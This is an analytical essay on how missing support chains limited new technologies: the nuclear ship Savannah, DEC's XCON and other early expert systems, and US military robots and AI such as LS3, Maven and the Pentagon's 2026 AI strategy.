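The government built the Savannah, the first nuclear merchant ship, to demonstrate the peaceful use of atomic power. It was 595 feet long and had seven cargo holds, but its passenger cabins and handsome public rooms took up space that an ordinary freighter would have filled with cargo. States Marine Lines' *N.S. Savannah* records that the company began operating the ship for the Department of Commerce in 1962.

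The first serious trouble was over pay. The engineers were paid more because of their long nuclear training. The deck officers, who traditionally earned more than engineers of the same rank, demanded that the old difference be restored, and an arbitrator sided with them. In May 1963 the engineers shut down the reactor in protest. The government ended its contract with States Marine and gave the ship to American Export Isbrandtsen Lines, whose officers belonged to a different union. The new engineers had to start the nuclear training from the beginning, so the ship lost about a year.

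A conventional ship would probably have sailed much sooner, because its owner could have hired licensed engineers from any port. The Savannah had only one trained crew. The Navy never faced this problem, because it set its own pay scales, its sailors could not strike, and it had hundreds of trained operators on other ships.

The Savannah had its own servicing facility at the Todd shipyard in Galveston, Texas. Babcock and Wilcox's *NS Savannah Galveston Outage Report* (1963) documents one stay there in 159 pages, including the inspections that the Coast Guard and the American Bureau of Shipping required. Workers practised refuelling on a model of the reactor. Unlike other freighters, the ship also needed a foreign government's agreement for each visit, so the operator had staff ashore to negotiate port calls.

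All this made the ship expensive. Its crew was about a third larger than that of a similar oil-burning freighter, and it cost roughly $2 million a year more in subsidies. Oil was cheap in the 1960s, so the saving on fuel fell far short of the difference. The government took the Savannah out of service in 1970 and removed its fuel in 1971. The steep rise in oil prices in 1973 would have made the ship look less extravagant, but nobody could have counted on that in 1970. The decision was reasonable for a demonstration ship that had already shown that a reactor could drive a freighter.

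The *Savannah* continued to cost money after its voyages ended. The Maritime Administration's *Ship Technical Description Post Decommissioning* (2023) records that the Galveston facility closed in 1975 and that no commercial yard in the United States services nuclear ships other than the Navy's. To dismantle the plant, the government had to bring contractors and their equipment to the ship and turn parts of the interior into offices and workshops. Workers removed the reactor vessel in November 2022, more than 51 years after the fuel was removed. Until then, somebody had to look after the ship under a nuclear licence. In 2008 the berth alone cost $588,380 a year, according to the Maritime Administration's *Baltimore Facility Wins Contract on N.S. Savannah* (2008).

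### Would more ships have spread the cost?

A fleet of ten Savannahs could have shared the Galveston facility, the training school, the refuelling model and the staff who negotiated port visits. It would also have had spare engineers when one crew stopped work. But each ship would still have needed a larger crew and its own reactor, and would have left behind a contaminated plant. More ships would have lowered the cost of support per voyage, but probably not enough to compete with oil at 1960s prices.

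The Soviet cargo ship Sevmorput offers some evidence that sharing a maintenance base helps keep a nuclear ship in service. It entered service in 1988 and used the base at Murmansk that already serviced nuclear icebreakers. After a long lay-up, it was still making voyages in the 2020s, whereas West Germany replaced the reactor in its only nuclear merchant ship with diesel engines around 1980. The shared base was only one of the Sevmorput's advantages, since it also had a state owner and an Arctic route on which fuel is hard to deliver.

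The US Navy told Congress in 2007 that building one nuclear cruiser every two years might save about $35 million on each submarine and $115 million on each carrier, because the makers of reactor parts would have more orders. It called this "probably the most optimistic estimate". If the Navy bought four submarines every two years and one carrier every five years, each cruiser would save it about $186 million on other ships. But a reactor added $600 million to $700 million to the price of a cruiser of the size the Navy was considering, so the savings would have covered less than a third of the increase.

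The extra cost is easier to justify on a ship that uses a lot of energy. The price of oil at which a nuclear ship and a conventional one cost the same over their lives is

$$p^* = \frac{K_n - K_c}{B}$$

where $K_n$ is the lifetime cost of the nuclear ship, $K_c$ is that of the conventional ship without its oil, and $B$ is the number of barrels the conventional ship would burn. A Navy study of 2006, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, put this price at $210 to $670 a barrel for a small surface warship and $70 to $225 for one of 21,000 to 26,000 tons. The lower figure in each pair is for a ship that spends a lot of time at sea. Oil cost about $74 a barrel at times that year. A large, busy warship might therefore have paid for its reactor, but the old cruisers, most of which displaced between 8,600 and 11,300 tons, probably would not have.

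### Plans in 2025 and 2026

Congress returned to the idea in 2008 and made nuclear power the rule for new cruisers, but in its 2011 budget the Navy proposed cancelling the next one. Debate about large surface warships revived in December 2025, after the Trump administration announced a new class of battleships beginning with BBG-1. Supporters of bigger and more capable ships now cite the old nuclear cruisers as a precedent.

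Any new nuclear surface warship would rely on the support chain that Rickover built. In 2011 only Newport News and Electric Boat, a submarine builder in Connecticut and Rhode Island, were certified to build nuclear ships. Ingalls in Mississippi had once built nuclear submarines, but its nuclear facility closed in 1980. The head of Naval Reactors told Congress that the two certified yards and the training schools could handle another class of ship, and other yards could have built the parts without reactors. That spare capacity is doubtful now, because the two yards have struggled for years to deliver submarines on time. The Navy planned to give the cancelled cruiser a reactor fuelled for the ship's whole life, which would at least avoid the refuelling that the Virginia-class cruisers faced.

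Plans for merchant ships are at an earlier stage. Several shipbuilders have published designs. In 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, agreed to revise its safety code for nuclear merchant ships, which dates from 1981 and covers only pressurised-water reactors. New rules could make port visits more predictable, though each government would still decide whether to admit a ship. An American owner would also need a commercial yard willing to service the reactor, and the United States has had none since the one in Galveston closed.

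## Expert systems in companies, 1980 to 1995

In January 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, began using a program called R1 to work out how the parts of each customer's order fitted together. R1, which DEC renamed XCON, was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists' knowledge. XCON became one of the most successful expert systems, but by 1987 DEC was changing about half of its rules every year. By 1992, companies had stopped using most of the other early commercial systems, apparently for reasons other than wrong answers.

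### How the rules work and how a new product breaks them

An expert system keeps its rules separate from the code that applies them. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) illustrates this with a payroll program. An ordinary payroll program has the tax rules built into its code and can only calculate pay. If the same rules were stored separately, an employee could also ask the program how much tax two more deductions would save.

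In R1, each rule had conditions and an action. The program stored a description of the order and searched for rules whose conditions matched it. It applied one of them, which changed the description, and then searched again. When two rules matched, it generally applied the more specific one. It stopped when no rule matched.

Take an invented company that sells computers with disk drives in cabinets. Its expert system has three rules:

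- If a drive has no cabinet with room for it, add a cabinet.
- If a cabinet holds four drives, mark it as full.
- If the order has more than two cabinets, add a second power unit.

The third rule works because one power unit can run eight drives, and two cabinets hold eight. The company then releases a drive that is half as tall but uses the same power. When a customer orders 12, the program puts them in three cabinets and adds a second power unit. The machine works, but the customer pays for one unnecessary cabinet.

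An engineer notices the waste and changes the second rule to allow eight of the new drives in a cabinet. The program now puts the 12 drives in two cabinets, so the third rule, which the engineer did not change, no longer applies. One power unit then has to run all 12 drives, and the machine fails.

Real rules had similar weaknesses. The University of Auckland gives a rough English version of an XCON rule about fitting disks into cabinets. The rule applies to every system except five named models of the VAX, DEC's main line of computers. If DEC had launched a sixth model that belonged with those five, the program would have wrongly applied the rule to it until somebody added it to the list.

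### R1's first year in the factory

DEC let customers choose their components one by one, so most of its systems were unique. A typical system had about 90 components. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the system. DEC had tried several times to automate this work with ordinary programs and failed.

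In December 1978, John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, offered to build DEC an expert system, later called R1. As McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981), DEC would not pay for one until he had shown that it could work. His prototype had about 250 rules and took three months to build. By September 1979 the program had 750 rules, because the specialists often remembered an exception only when they saw R1 get it wrong. DEC also needed a database of the 420 components it sold for the VAX. Nobody in the company had all the facts in one place, and collecting them took another three months.

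DEC then tested R1 on 50 recent orders. Six specialists checked the results, which took eight hours for the first order and about an hour for most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in finer details than the human editors worked out. People at DEC expected that R1 would soon get at least 90 percent of orders right. But between May and December 1980, factory staff reported problems with about 40 percent of orders.

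The 40 percent overstates R1's failures because it includes problems that R1 didn't cause. According to McDermott, the reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the order as typed in, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If each report described one problem, the first three groups affected about 24 percent of orders. The rate in the test was also 24 percent, with 12 mistakes in 50 orders, if no order had more than one. R1 may therefore have done about as well in the factories as in the test, even though McDermott and a DEC engineer had corrected the mistakes that the specialists found. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

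One complaint was about how R1 handled incomplete orders, not about its accuracy. About 20 percent of orders arrived with parts missing, and R1 added them, as its designers had intended. But the factory normally assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it could not use R1's diagrams for these orders. McDermott and two DEC employees fixed this with less than a month's work by having R1 configure such orders a second time without the added parts.

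### The people who kept XCON current

DEC started using R1 before it had a group to maintain the system. One engineer corrected the component data, and McDermott corrected the rules on monthly visits. The former technical editor for the VAX model became R1's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before they went to the technicians.

In May 1980 DEC decided on a support group of 12 people: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to work on how information passed between R1 and the departments that used it. The group was fully staffed by December.

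The five rule maintainers each needed about three months to learn OPS5, the language the rules were written in. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, puts the whole handover at about a year, with a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Both figures can be right if learning the language was the easier part of the job. Polit explains in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that most of the group were engineers with no background in AI. He also thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

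By early 1981 McDermott could write of R1's "newfound reliability". If missing support was the problem, we would expect R1 to recover once support arrived, as it did. But Carnegie Mellon did most of the development work in 1980, so DEC's new group deserves only part of the credit.

The number of rules kept rising, apart from one fall when McDermott's team rewrote the program:

| Date | Rules | Stage |
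|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for the 50-order test |
| June 1980 | 500 | After the rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all DEC's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covering all VAX-11 systems made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC writing a successor |

Much of R1's growth came from new demands. Of the 350 rules added in the second half of 1980, only about 100 filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed. The rest let R1 handle incomplete orders, customers' special requirements and the layout of equipment in a room.

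The figures for 1987 come from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. They report that about 50 percent of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly 60 rules a week. A simple model gives an idea of what would have happened if DEC had stopped this work. If an order depends on $k$ rules, and a share $f$ of all rules goes out of date each week, the share of orders that the program still gets right after $t$ weeks is about

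$$S = (1-f)^{kt}$$

Changing half the rules in a year means changing about 1 percent a week. Many of these changes must have been improvements rather than corrections. If only one in ten was needed to get current orders right, $f$ is 0.1 percent. If an order depends on 100 rules, the program would then get 67 percent of orders right after four weeks and 27 percent after thirteen. These inputs are guesses, but even if the decay were five times slower, only about a third of orders would be right after a year.

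With maintenance, XCON performed well. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent. By one estimate, it saved $25 million a year by speeding up assembly, reducing the number of free parts given to customers to make up for mistakes, and making customers more satisfied. Customer satisfaction is hard to value in dollars, so the estimate is rough.

DEC could afford XCON's support group because the system handled so many orders. If it handled about 13,000 a year, it saved roughly $1,900 on each. If each of the 12 people in the original group cost DEC $100,000 a year, the savings on about 640 orders would have paid for the whole group. At the same rates, a company with 100 orders a year would have saved enough to pay two people. The nuclear cargo ship Savannah had the same problem, because a single ship had to cover the cost of its own servicing facility and trained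 crew.

DEC had to repeat the handover with XSEL, an expert system that helped sales staff choose components. XCON's maintainers had no time to look after a second system, so the company trained more people. It then set up a permanent programme, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. DEC was still using expert systems to configure orders in 1989, when Barker and O'Connor published *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a review of ten years' lessons.

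### What happened to the other early systems

T. Grandon Gill, an American researcher on business computing, followed up less famous systems in *Early Expert-Systems* (1995). Gill took a catalogue of commercial expert systems compiled in 1987 and traced an important subset of them by telephone. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, while companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

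The true survival rate may have been lower, because companies are more likely to publicise a system they are proud of, and a system whose staff have all left is hard to trace by telephone. However, five years is a fairly long time in business computing. Showing that expert systems fell out of use unusually early would require comparing them with ordinary programs from 1987.

Many systems were short-lived, mainly, it seemed, because users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed. Gill found that failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain why so many systems were short-lived.

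Two of these, lost developers and failed handovers, are gaps in the support chain. The early history of R1 helps explain why they could be fatal. McDermott found that adding rules one at a time had made the program convoluted and hard for a maintainer to understand. Rewriting it took four months of work, longer than he expected, even though he had built the original himself. Someone who had inherited the rules would have found this much harder. Developers were also scarce. Even at DEC, which had close ties to university laboratories, several groups competed for the few AI specialists available.

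It is less clear how often companies abandoned systems because of the cost of upkeep. Gill's finding on economic goals suggests that most of the abandoned systems had been worth their cost. But a project's goals may have covered only the cost of building the system, with upkeep later falling on another department's budget. A system could then have met its economic goals even though nobody was willing to pay for its maintenance.

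Users may reject a system because it does not fit the way they work, as with R1's diagrams for incomplete orders, or because it threatens their jobs. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, advise managers to shape users' expectations and to understand how the system will affect their work. DEC managed this well, perhaps partly by luck. It made a technical editor the program's supervisor, and R1's champions took care not to promise too much. McDermott thought a few determined opponents could have ended the project.

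A change of priorities is closer to what happened to the Wampanoag, which was built for a war that never came. A company that drops a product no longer needs the expert system that configures it, even if the system's rules are well maintained.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more favourable picture than Gill's evidence. It found published records of 440 systems in use, some of which cut tasks from days to minutes. But people rarely publish articles about systems they have abandoned, and a system in use when it was written about may have been dropped a year later. The survey is good evidence that expert systems could do useful work in many kinds of business, but it cannot show how long they lasted.

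The size of an expert system probably affected whether it succeeded. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) found only a few successful large applications but many small ones that brought real benefits. A small system needs less upkeep, and the specialist who uses it may be able to correct the rules, but it is also more vulnerable if one person leaves.

### MYCIN, which doctors never used in routine care

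In 1972, researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, an expert system that recommended drugs for infections. In a blinded evaluation published in 1979, MYCIN recommended an acceptable treatment more often than infectious disease specialists did, but it never entered routine clinical use. Its builders came to think they had paid too little attention to doctors' attitudes and to how doctors would use the program. They titled a 1982 editorial "Good Advice is Not Enough" and extensively revised MYCIN's methods for their next system, ONCOCIN.

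The usual explanation for why hospitals did not use MYCIN is practical. Somebody had to type in each patient's details, because hospitals in the 1970s had no computer systems that could supply them. A writer quoted by Interweave Consulting (2017) objects that hospitals solved those problems long ago and still do not use MYCIN. The objection is weak because a hospital today would have other reasons to avoid drug advice from the 1970s. Upkeep may also have been a problem. According to the timeline in KubeDojo's *Rules, Experts, and the Knowledge Bottleneck*, the Stanford team retired MYCIN's rules in 1978, a year before the evaluation appeared. If that is right, a hospital impressed by the results would have had to find its own people to keep the rules up to date.

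### Brittle rules and cheaper computers

Some people who knew the industry blame the technology itself. A former industry analyst writes in Software Memories' *AI memories* that expert systems handled data poorly and that their rules were hard to debug and maintain. Critics also call such systems brittle because they fail badly on cases their rules do not cover. On this view, better support would have delayed the end of expert systems but not prevented it.

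XCON was brittle, since any unfamiliar combination of parts could produce a wrong diagram. DEC dealt with this by adding and correcting rules, and in 1987 Soloway and colleagues still called the program's performance satisfactory. But they reported that XCON was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing its successor in RIME, a new language meant to make maintenance easier.

The number of ways in which rules can interfere with each other grows faster than the number of rules. Among $n$ rules there are

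$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. The 750 rules of 1979 made about 281,000 pairs, and the 6,200 rules of 1987 made about 19 million. That is 68 times as many pairs from about eight times as many rules. DEC grouped the rules by task, so most pairs could never interfere, but a maintainer still had to know which ones could. This is a real weakness of the design. It does not explain why companies gave up much smaller systems that still met their technical goals.

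Cheaper computers are a less convincing explanation for abandonment. Butler Cox advised in 1983 that expert systems were too expensive and risky for most uses, but by 1987 judged that they had become cheaper, more reliable and much easier to build. Falling costs therefore helped users. R1 had already moved to a VAX, one of DEC's own general-purpose machines, in 1980. Each order then took 15 minutes of computing time, and a faster version of OPS5 was expected to cut this to about a minute and a half.

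The firms that sold expert-system software were more vulnerable to changes in technology. One of them, Intellicorp, switched to object-oriented programming, another way of organising software, which the former analyst thinks suited its product better. Inflated expectations hurt these firms too. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built R1) described "deep unease" among AI researchers despite the commercial excitement (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, *The Dark Ages of AI*, 1985). Forecasters had predicted a market of $4 billion, and according to Gill it turned out to be about a tenth of that, though this shortfall does not mean that the software failed the companies that bought it.

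*Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), a trade newsletter's annual review, reported that users had found that the technology worked, but that their computing departments were sceptical. It also reported that buyers were turning to products that ran on mainframes, the large central computers that those departments already maintained. This suggests that buyers wanted expert systems to share existing support arrangements rather than need separate ones. The newsletter's editor admitted that his method was "less than scientific", since he relied on sellers' figures and talks with selected companies.

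Brittleness and missing support are hard to separate, as defects and repairs were with the Girardoni rifle. Rules that go out of date with every new product are a design weakness, and they are also why a company needs maintainers. DEC could afford maintainers because it had thousands of orders a year. If a smaller company lost its only developer, a replacement might have needed a year to learn the work, judging by DEC's training programme. Abandoning the system at that point was often sensible, even if it still gave good answers. If the company had made a mistake, it was that it paid for the system without planning who would maintain it.

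## Robots and AI in the US armed forces, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 the US Marine Corps put a four-legged carrier robot into storage, mainly because it was too loud. Nobody knew how Marines would repair it in the field either, but the robot never got far enough for repairs to become the deciding factor. The Pentagon has since become a much keener buyer. In January 2026 it told its staff to put the newest AI models into use within 30 days of their release, although approving a system for a military network can take more than a year.

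### The robot mule

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted the Legged Squad Support System, or LS3, to carry a squad's packs over rough ground. The agency worked with the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and paid the robotics firm Boston Dynamics $32 million under the first contract. According to VOA, the robot could reportedly carry about 400 pounds for up to 24 hours without an operator. In a squad of 13, that would take about 31 pounds off each Marine. Troops could also have used the robot to recharge their radios on patrol, according to DARPA's *LS3 Pack Mule*.

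LS3 climbed and descended a hill in its first outdoor assessment in January 2012, and two years of tests with Marines and soldiers followed. In 2013, Marines at Fort Devens, Massachusetts, learned to control the robot and work it into basic formations, according to a photo caption from the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. In the summer of 2014, it joined patrols during Rim of the Pacific, a large military exercise, where it crossed rugged ground and responded to commands.

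The Marines' main complaint was that the robot's petrol engine sounded like a lawnmower. *Marine Corps Shelves Futuristic Robo Mule Due to Noise Concerns* (Seck, 2015) quotes a lab spokesman as saying that the Marines saw "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". The developers knew about the noise by 2013, when a second contract, worth almost $10 million, provided for a quieter power supply. The noise was a design defect that more spares or trained mechanics could not have fixed.

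With the last of the money, the team built a smaller electric robot called Spot, which Marines tested in September 2015. Spot was quiet, but it carried only about 40 pounds, or three pounds per Marine, and a person had to steer it. The Marine Corps planned no further work on either Spot or the LS3. Quietness alone was not enough, but we can't tell from Spot whether the Marines would have wanted a quiet LS3.

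Seck also lists field repair and fitting the robot into a normal patrol as problems without clear solutions. Repair would have been a serious problem, since a squad whose robot broke down far from a road would have had to leave it behind or carry its load. The robot might have been made to fit into patrols, since the Marines at Fort Devens had made a start on this in open terrain. But its noise was a problem before either of these could matter, just as the Austrian air rifle broke down before its missing pumps could matter.

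Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, objected to the word "shelved". According to TweakTown, he told reporters that LS3 was research into whether legged robots were feasible and was never a candidate for deployment. That would explain why nobody had planned its repair. However, the head of the Marine Corps had said in 2012 that the robot was getting close to something Marines might use, so at least one possible customer saw it as more than research. Either way, the decision to stop was reasonable because the robot was so noisy.

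### Keeping Maven working

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to use software to find objects and people in surveillance footage. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) later took over much of the work. The Maven Smart System, a related product from the data company Palantir, combines data from several sources on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract for the system worth up to $480 million. A year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion because officials expected many more military users, they told DefenseScoop.

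Such a system first needs current data. Image-recognition models learn from labelled pictures, which go out of date as equipment and tactics change. An enemy can also deliberately speed this up. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes how US Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys. Retraining therefore depends on a steady supply of new, labelled pictures. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, described the Army's data as scattered and unlabelled.

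Pentagon contracts often fail to secure the right to train AI on data from the department's own operations, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and the article argues for more testing, but its claim about data is consistent with what auditors heard. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that Maven officials held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contract staff about data rights and still wanted more training on the subject afterwards.

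A model that handles secret data has to run on computers approved for that purpose. It may also have to run without a link to any data centre. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the military to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations. Computers small enough for troops to carry run weaker models, so a unit that loses its link may get less accurate results.

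Each retrained model needs a new test. The most recent public figures for Maven come from evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which found that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. A less accurate but much faster system can still be useful if people check its results. But Maven has changed a great deal since 2024, and without newer figures outsiders cannot tell whether it is now as accurate as human analysts.

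Maven's early contracts made it harder to insist on improvement. NGA officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. The officials then found they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries the project relied on. NGA is now adding measures of model performance before it awards the next contracts.

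The system also needs an authority to operate, an official decision that it is secure enough for a government network. The decision does not cover accuracy, so an approved model can still mistake a bus for a missile launcher.

Finally, people have to judge the outputs, and faster software gives them more to judge. An NGA official said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, had raised it to 5,000. The number of reviewers needed is

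$$n = \frac{N\,m}{60\,h}$$

where $N$ is the number of targets a day, $m$ the minutes spent on each and $h$ the hours in a reviewer's shift. If a proper check takes ten minutes and reviewers work 12-hour shifts, 100 targets need two people, 1,000 need 14 and 5,000 need 70. Ten minutes is a guess, and probably a low one, since US doctrine calls for positive identification, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review.

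The military rarely works at the highest of these rates. In the 2026 war with Iran it struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Five reviewers could check that many at ten minutes each. The risk is greater on days like the first, when the military used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Intelligence officials have also stated a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, which would take 167 reviewers working at the same time.

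A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed 156 people by Kane and Chaudhry's count and more than 175 by Steckler's. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than AI. If so, the military lacked current data, which any targeting system needs, with or without AI. In May 2026 the military was still investigating the strike.

### Support that came after the growth

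On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. This status gives a system its own line in the defence budget. His memo listed almost two dozen tasks, including moving the system's administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Northern Command expected no disruption and Transportation Command had no concerns, but most of the other commands declined to discuss the move.

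Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer who works at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told DefenseScoop that the armed services do not start organising training, maintenance and facilities until they see that a system is a programme of record (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). She thinks this is why Maven had no formal training and too little computing power.

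Probasco also thinks Maven would not have grown as it did if it had become a programme of record earlier, because it succeeded with very little structure. DEC also started using its expert system before setting up a support group for it, but factory staff could see when a computer's parts did not fit together and reported the problem. Maven's users may never learn whether the software had correctly identified a building they struck, so its mistakes are less likely to be corrected through use.

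Officials from Project Linchpin told GAO that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure that keeps it running. Maven's officials have studied their costs over time and now have an estimate that includes sustainment.

In at least one case, the Army rejected a running cost before committing to it. It wanted AI to help aim the weapons of the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle, and received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The total would have been more than $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of about 1,700 vehicles. Unlike the cost of a shared support group such as DEC's, the licence cost per vehicle would not fall as the fleet grew. The Army still wants the technology and is looking for a cheaper licence.

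### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy on 9 January that treats delay as the main danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed it, ordered the digital office to arrange for the forces to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. Its targets include rules on testing, contracting, hiring and authority to operate. Seven "pace-setting projects", including a network of AI agents for planning battles, were to give their first demonstrations within six months.

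The figures that Kane and Chaudhry collected show how far the 30-day target is from existing practice:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Put a new model into use, under the January strategy | 30 days |
| Get an authority to operate | up to 12 to 18 months |
| Accredit a Pentagon-owned computing facility | 6 to 18 months |
| Accredit a classified or complex facility | more than 2 years |
| Clear a new engineer to handle secrets | most of a year |

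Getting authority to operate is a bigger obstacle than providing buildings and engineers, which the Pentagon can use for more than one model. Officials traditionally review a fixed version of the software, so if a supplier releases a new model every four months, three newer versions will be out by the end of a 12-month review. Congress has written continuous authorisation into law, along with rules for one service to accept another's approval. But in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting an authorisation in under six months.

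Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that an old model is itself a risk. He wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a system may not behave as its users intend. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, by Lopez, reports a speech from the same month in which he said the department would treat obstacles to testing, contracting and data sharing as operational risks. This view has precedents. Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and Marines died because of delays in sending mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan.

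The department can also cite GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The site launched 54 days after the order, and CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports 1.7 million active users by August. This is strong evidence that the Pentagon can distribute software quickly and that its staff want to try it, but weaker evidence of how much work the software does. Users had processed about 11 million documents, on average fewer than seven each, although many may have asked questions without uploading anything.

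Critics argue that the department removed the old checks before building new ones. In the strategy, Hegseth did promise investment in computing, demand lists of available data within 30 days, and tell every part of the department to submit plans for hiring and training AI staff within 60 days. But the board could start waiving rules at its first meeting, while the plans alone would not supply units with engineers. By August, Kane and Chaudhry found that the department had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and said nothing about their status. It had also not set up a test environment, an evaluation team or an oversight committee for AI that Congress had authorised, although all three deadlines had passed.

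A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the 30-day demand and also called for reliable and controllable AI. It neither made any office responsible for checking this nor directed money to the work. The digital office's Responsible AI team took on the task but lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office in May 2025, so it is not well placed to help. Kane and Chaudhry put the loss at roughly half the staff and Steckler at nearly 74 percent, perhaps because he includes contractors. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the department went from one approved supplier of advanced models on its most secret networks to eight. Having more suppliers makes the department less dependent on any one, but also adds to the testing. If each supplier releases three models a year, testers have to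 examine 24, or two a month.

Users may trust an automatic system too much when nobody has explained where it fails. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries worked largely automatically, and a later inquiry found that operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions no longer held. The Patriot had been tested for decades, so more testing alone would not have been enough. The crews also needed the training and information to overrule it.

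Kane and Chaudhry suggest speeding up the security review, with provisional approval and constant monitoring, while keeping a separate test of whether the model does its job. This seems better than waiving all checks or returning to the old timetable. Faults in a chatbot that drafts memos are tolerable, and staff can find them while using it, but a model that picks targets should have to match human analysts on secret test data before it is used, even if that takes more than 30 days.

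### Drones and the units that would fly them

Most military drones still depend on their pilots. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examines what the armed forces would have to change to use autonomous drones, and finds that buying them may be easier than integrating them into units.

Steckler's main example is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with the Shadow, a medium-sized reconnaissance drone, from 2014 to 2025. His own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing. Infantry brigades had found the Shadow useful, but a former operator says aviation units saw it as "just a liability". It took a long time to launch, could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle, and had a faulty link that busy pilots had to sort out in the cockpit. Some units deployed without their Shadows.

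The Army had moved a device that worked in one part of the organisation to another where it did not fit, so more spares and training would not have fixed these faults. It was also slow to notice, since junior officers had few ways to report failure and the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024. An army can therefore keep supporting a device for years after its users have quietly rejected it.

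Small drones pose a different problem because they need many pilots. Operators of larger Army drones train for at least a year. A new Army course in small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and the Marine Corps has six courses of two to 15 days. Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective at the front. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. To match that number with its course alone, the Army would need more than 8,000 students in each class. The United States doesn't need that many pilots in peacetime, but the Army plans to make or buy millions of drones within two to three years. Steckler thinks existing training suits a fleet in the low thousands.

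Large numbers of drones also strain the supply of ordinary equipment. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch medium and larger drones break after roughly 20 launches, according to an American manufacturer's representative. A unit launching ten drones a day would wear out one every two days. Units must also store and transport batteries in harsh conditions, and engineers spend hours getting new AI software to work with drones from different workshops. Every additional type of drone adds to the burden, as every new rifle cartridge did for Ripley in the Civil War.

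The armed forces would need doctrine on who commands the drones and how drones share airspace with helicopters and artillery shells. Human controllers now keep aircraft apart using set procedures, which would be too slow for large numbers of drones. Units must also divide up radio frequencies to avoid jamming their own aircraft, which has proved hard in Ukraine. Autonomy could reduce the need for radio links, but commanders would then need rules for what a drone may do when nobody can contact it.

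The Pentagon started the Replicator programme in 2023 and promised several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025. It delivered only hundreds, with no new doctrine. Officials involved blamed purchasing procedures for much of the shortfall, so the lack of doctrine does not explain the low number. The lack of doctrine would have affected the units that received the drones, which had no guidance on how to use them.

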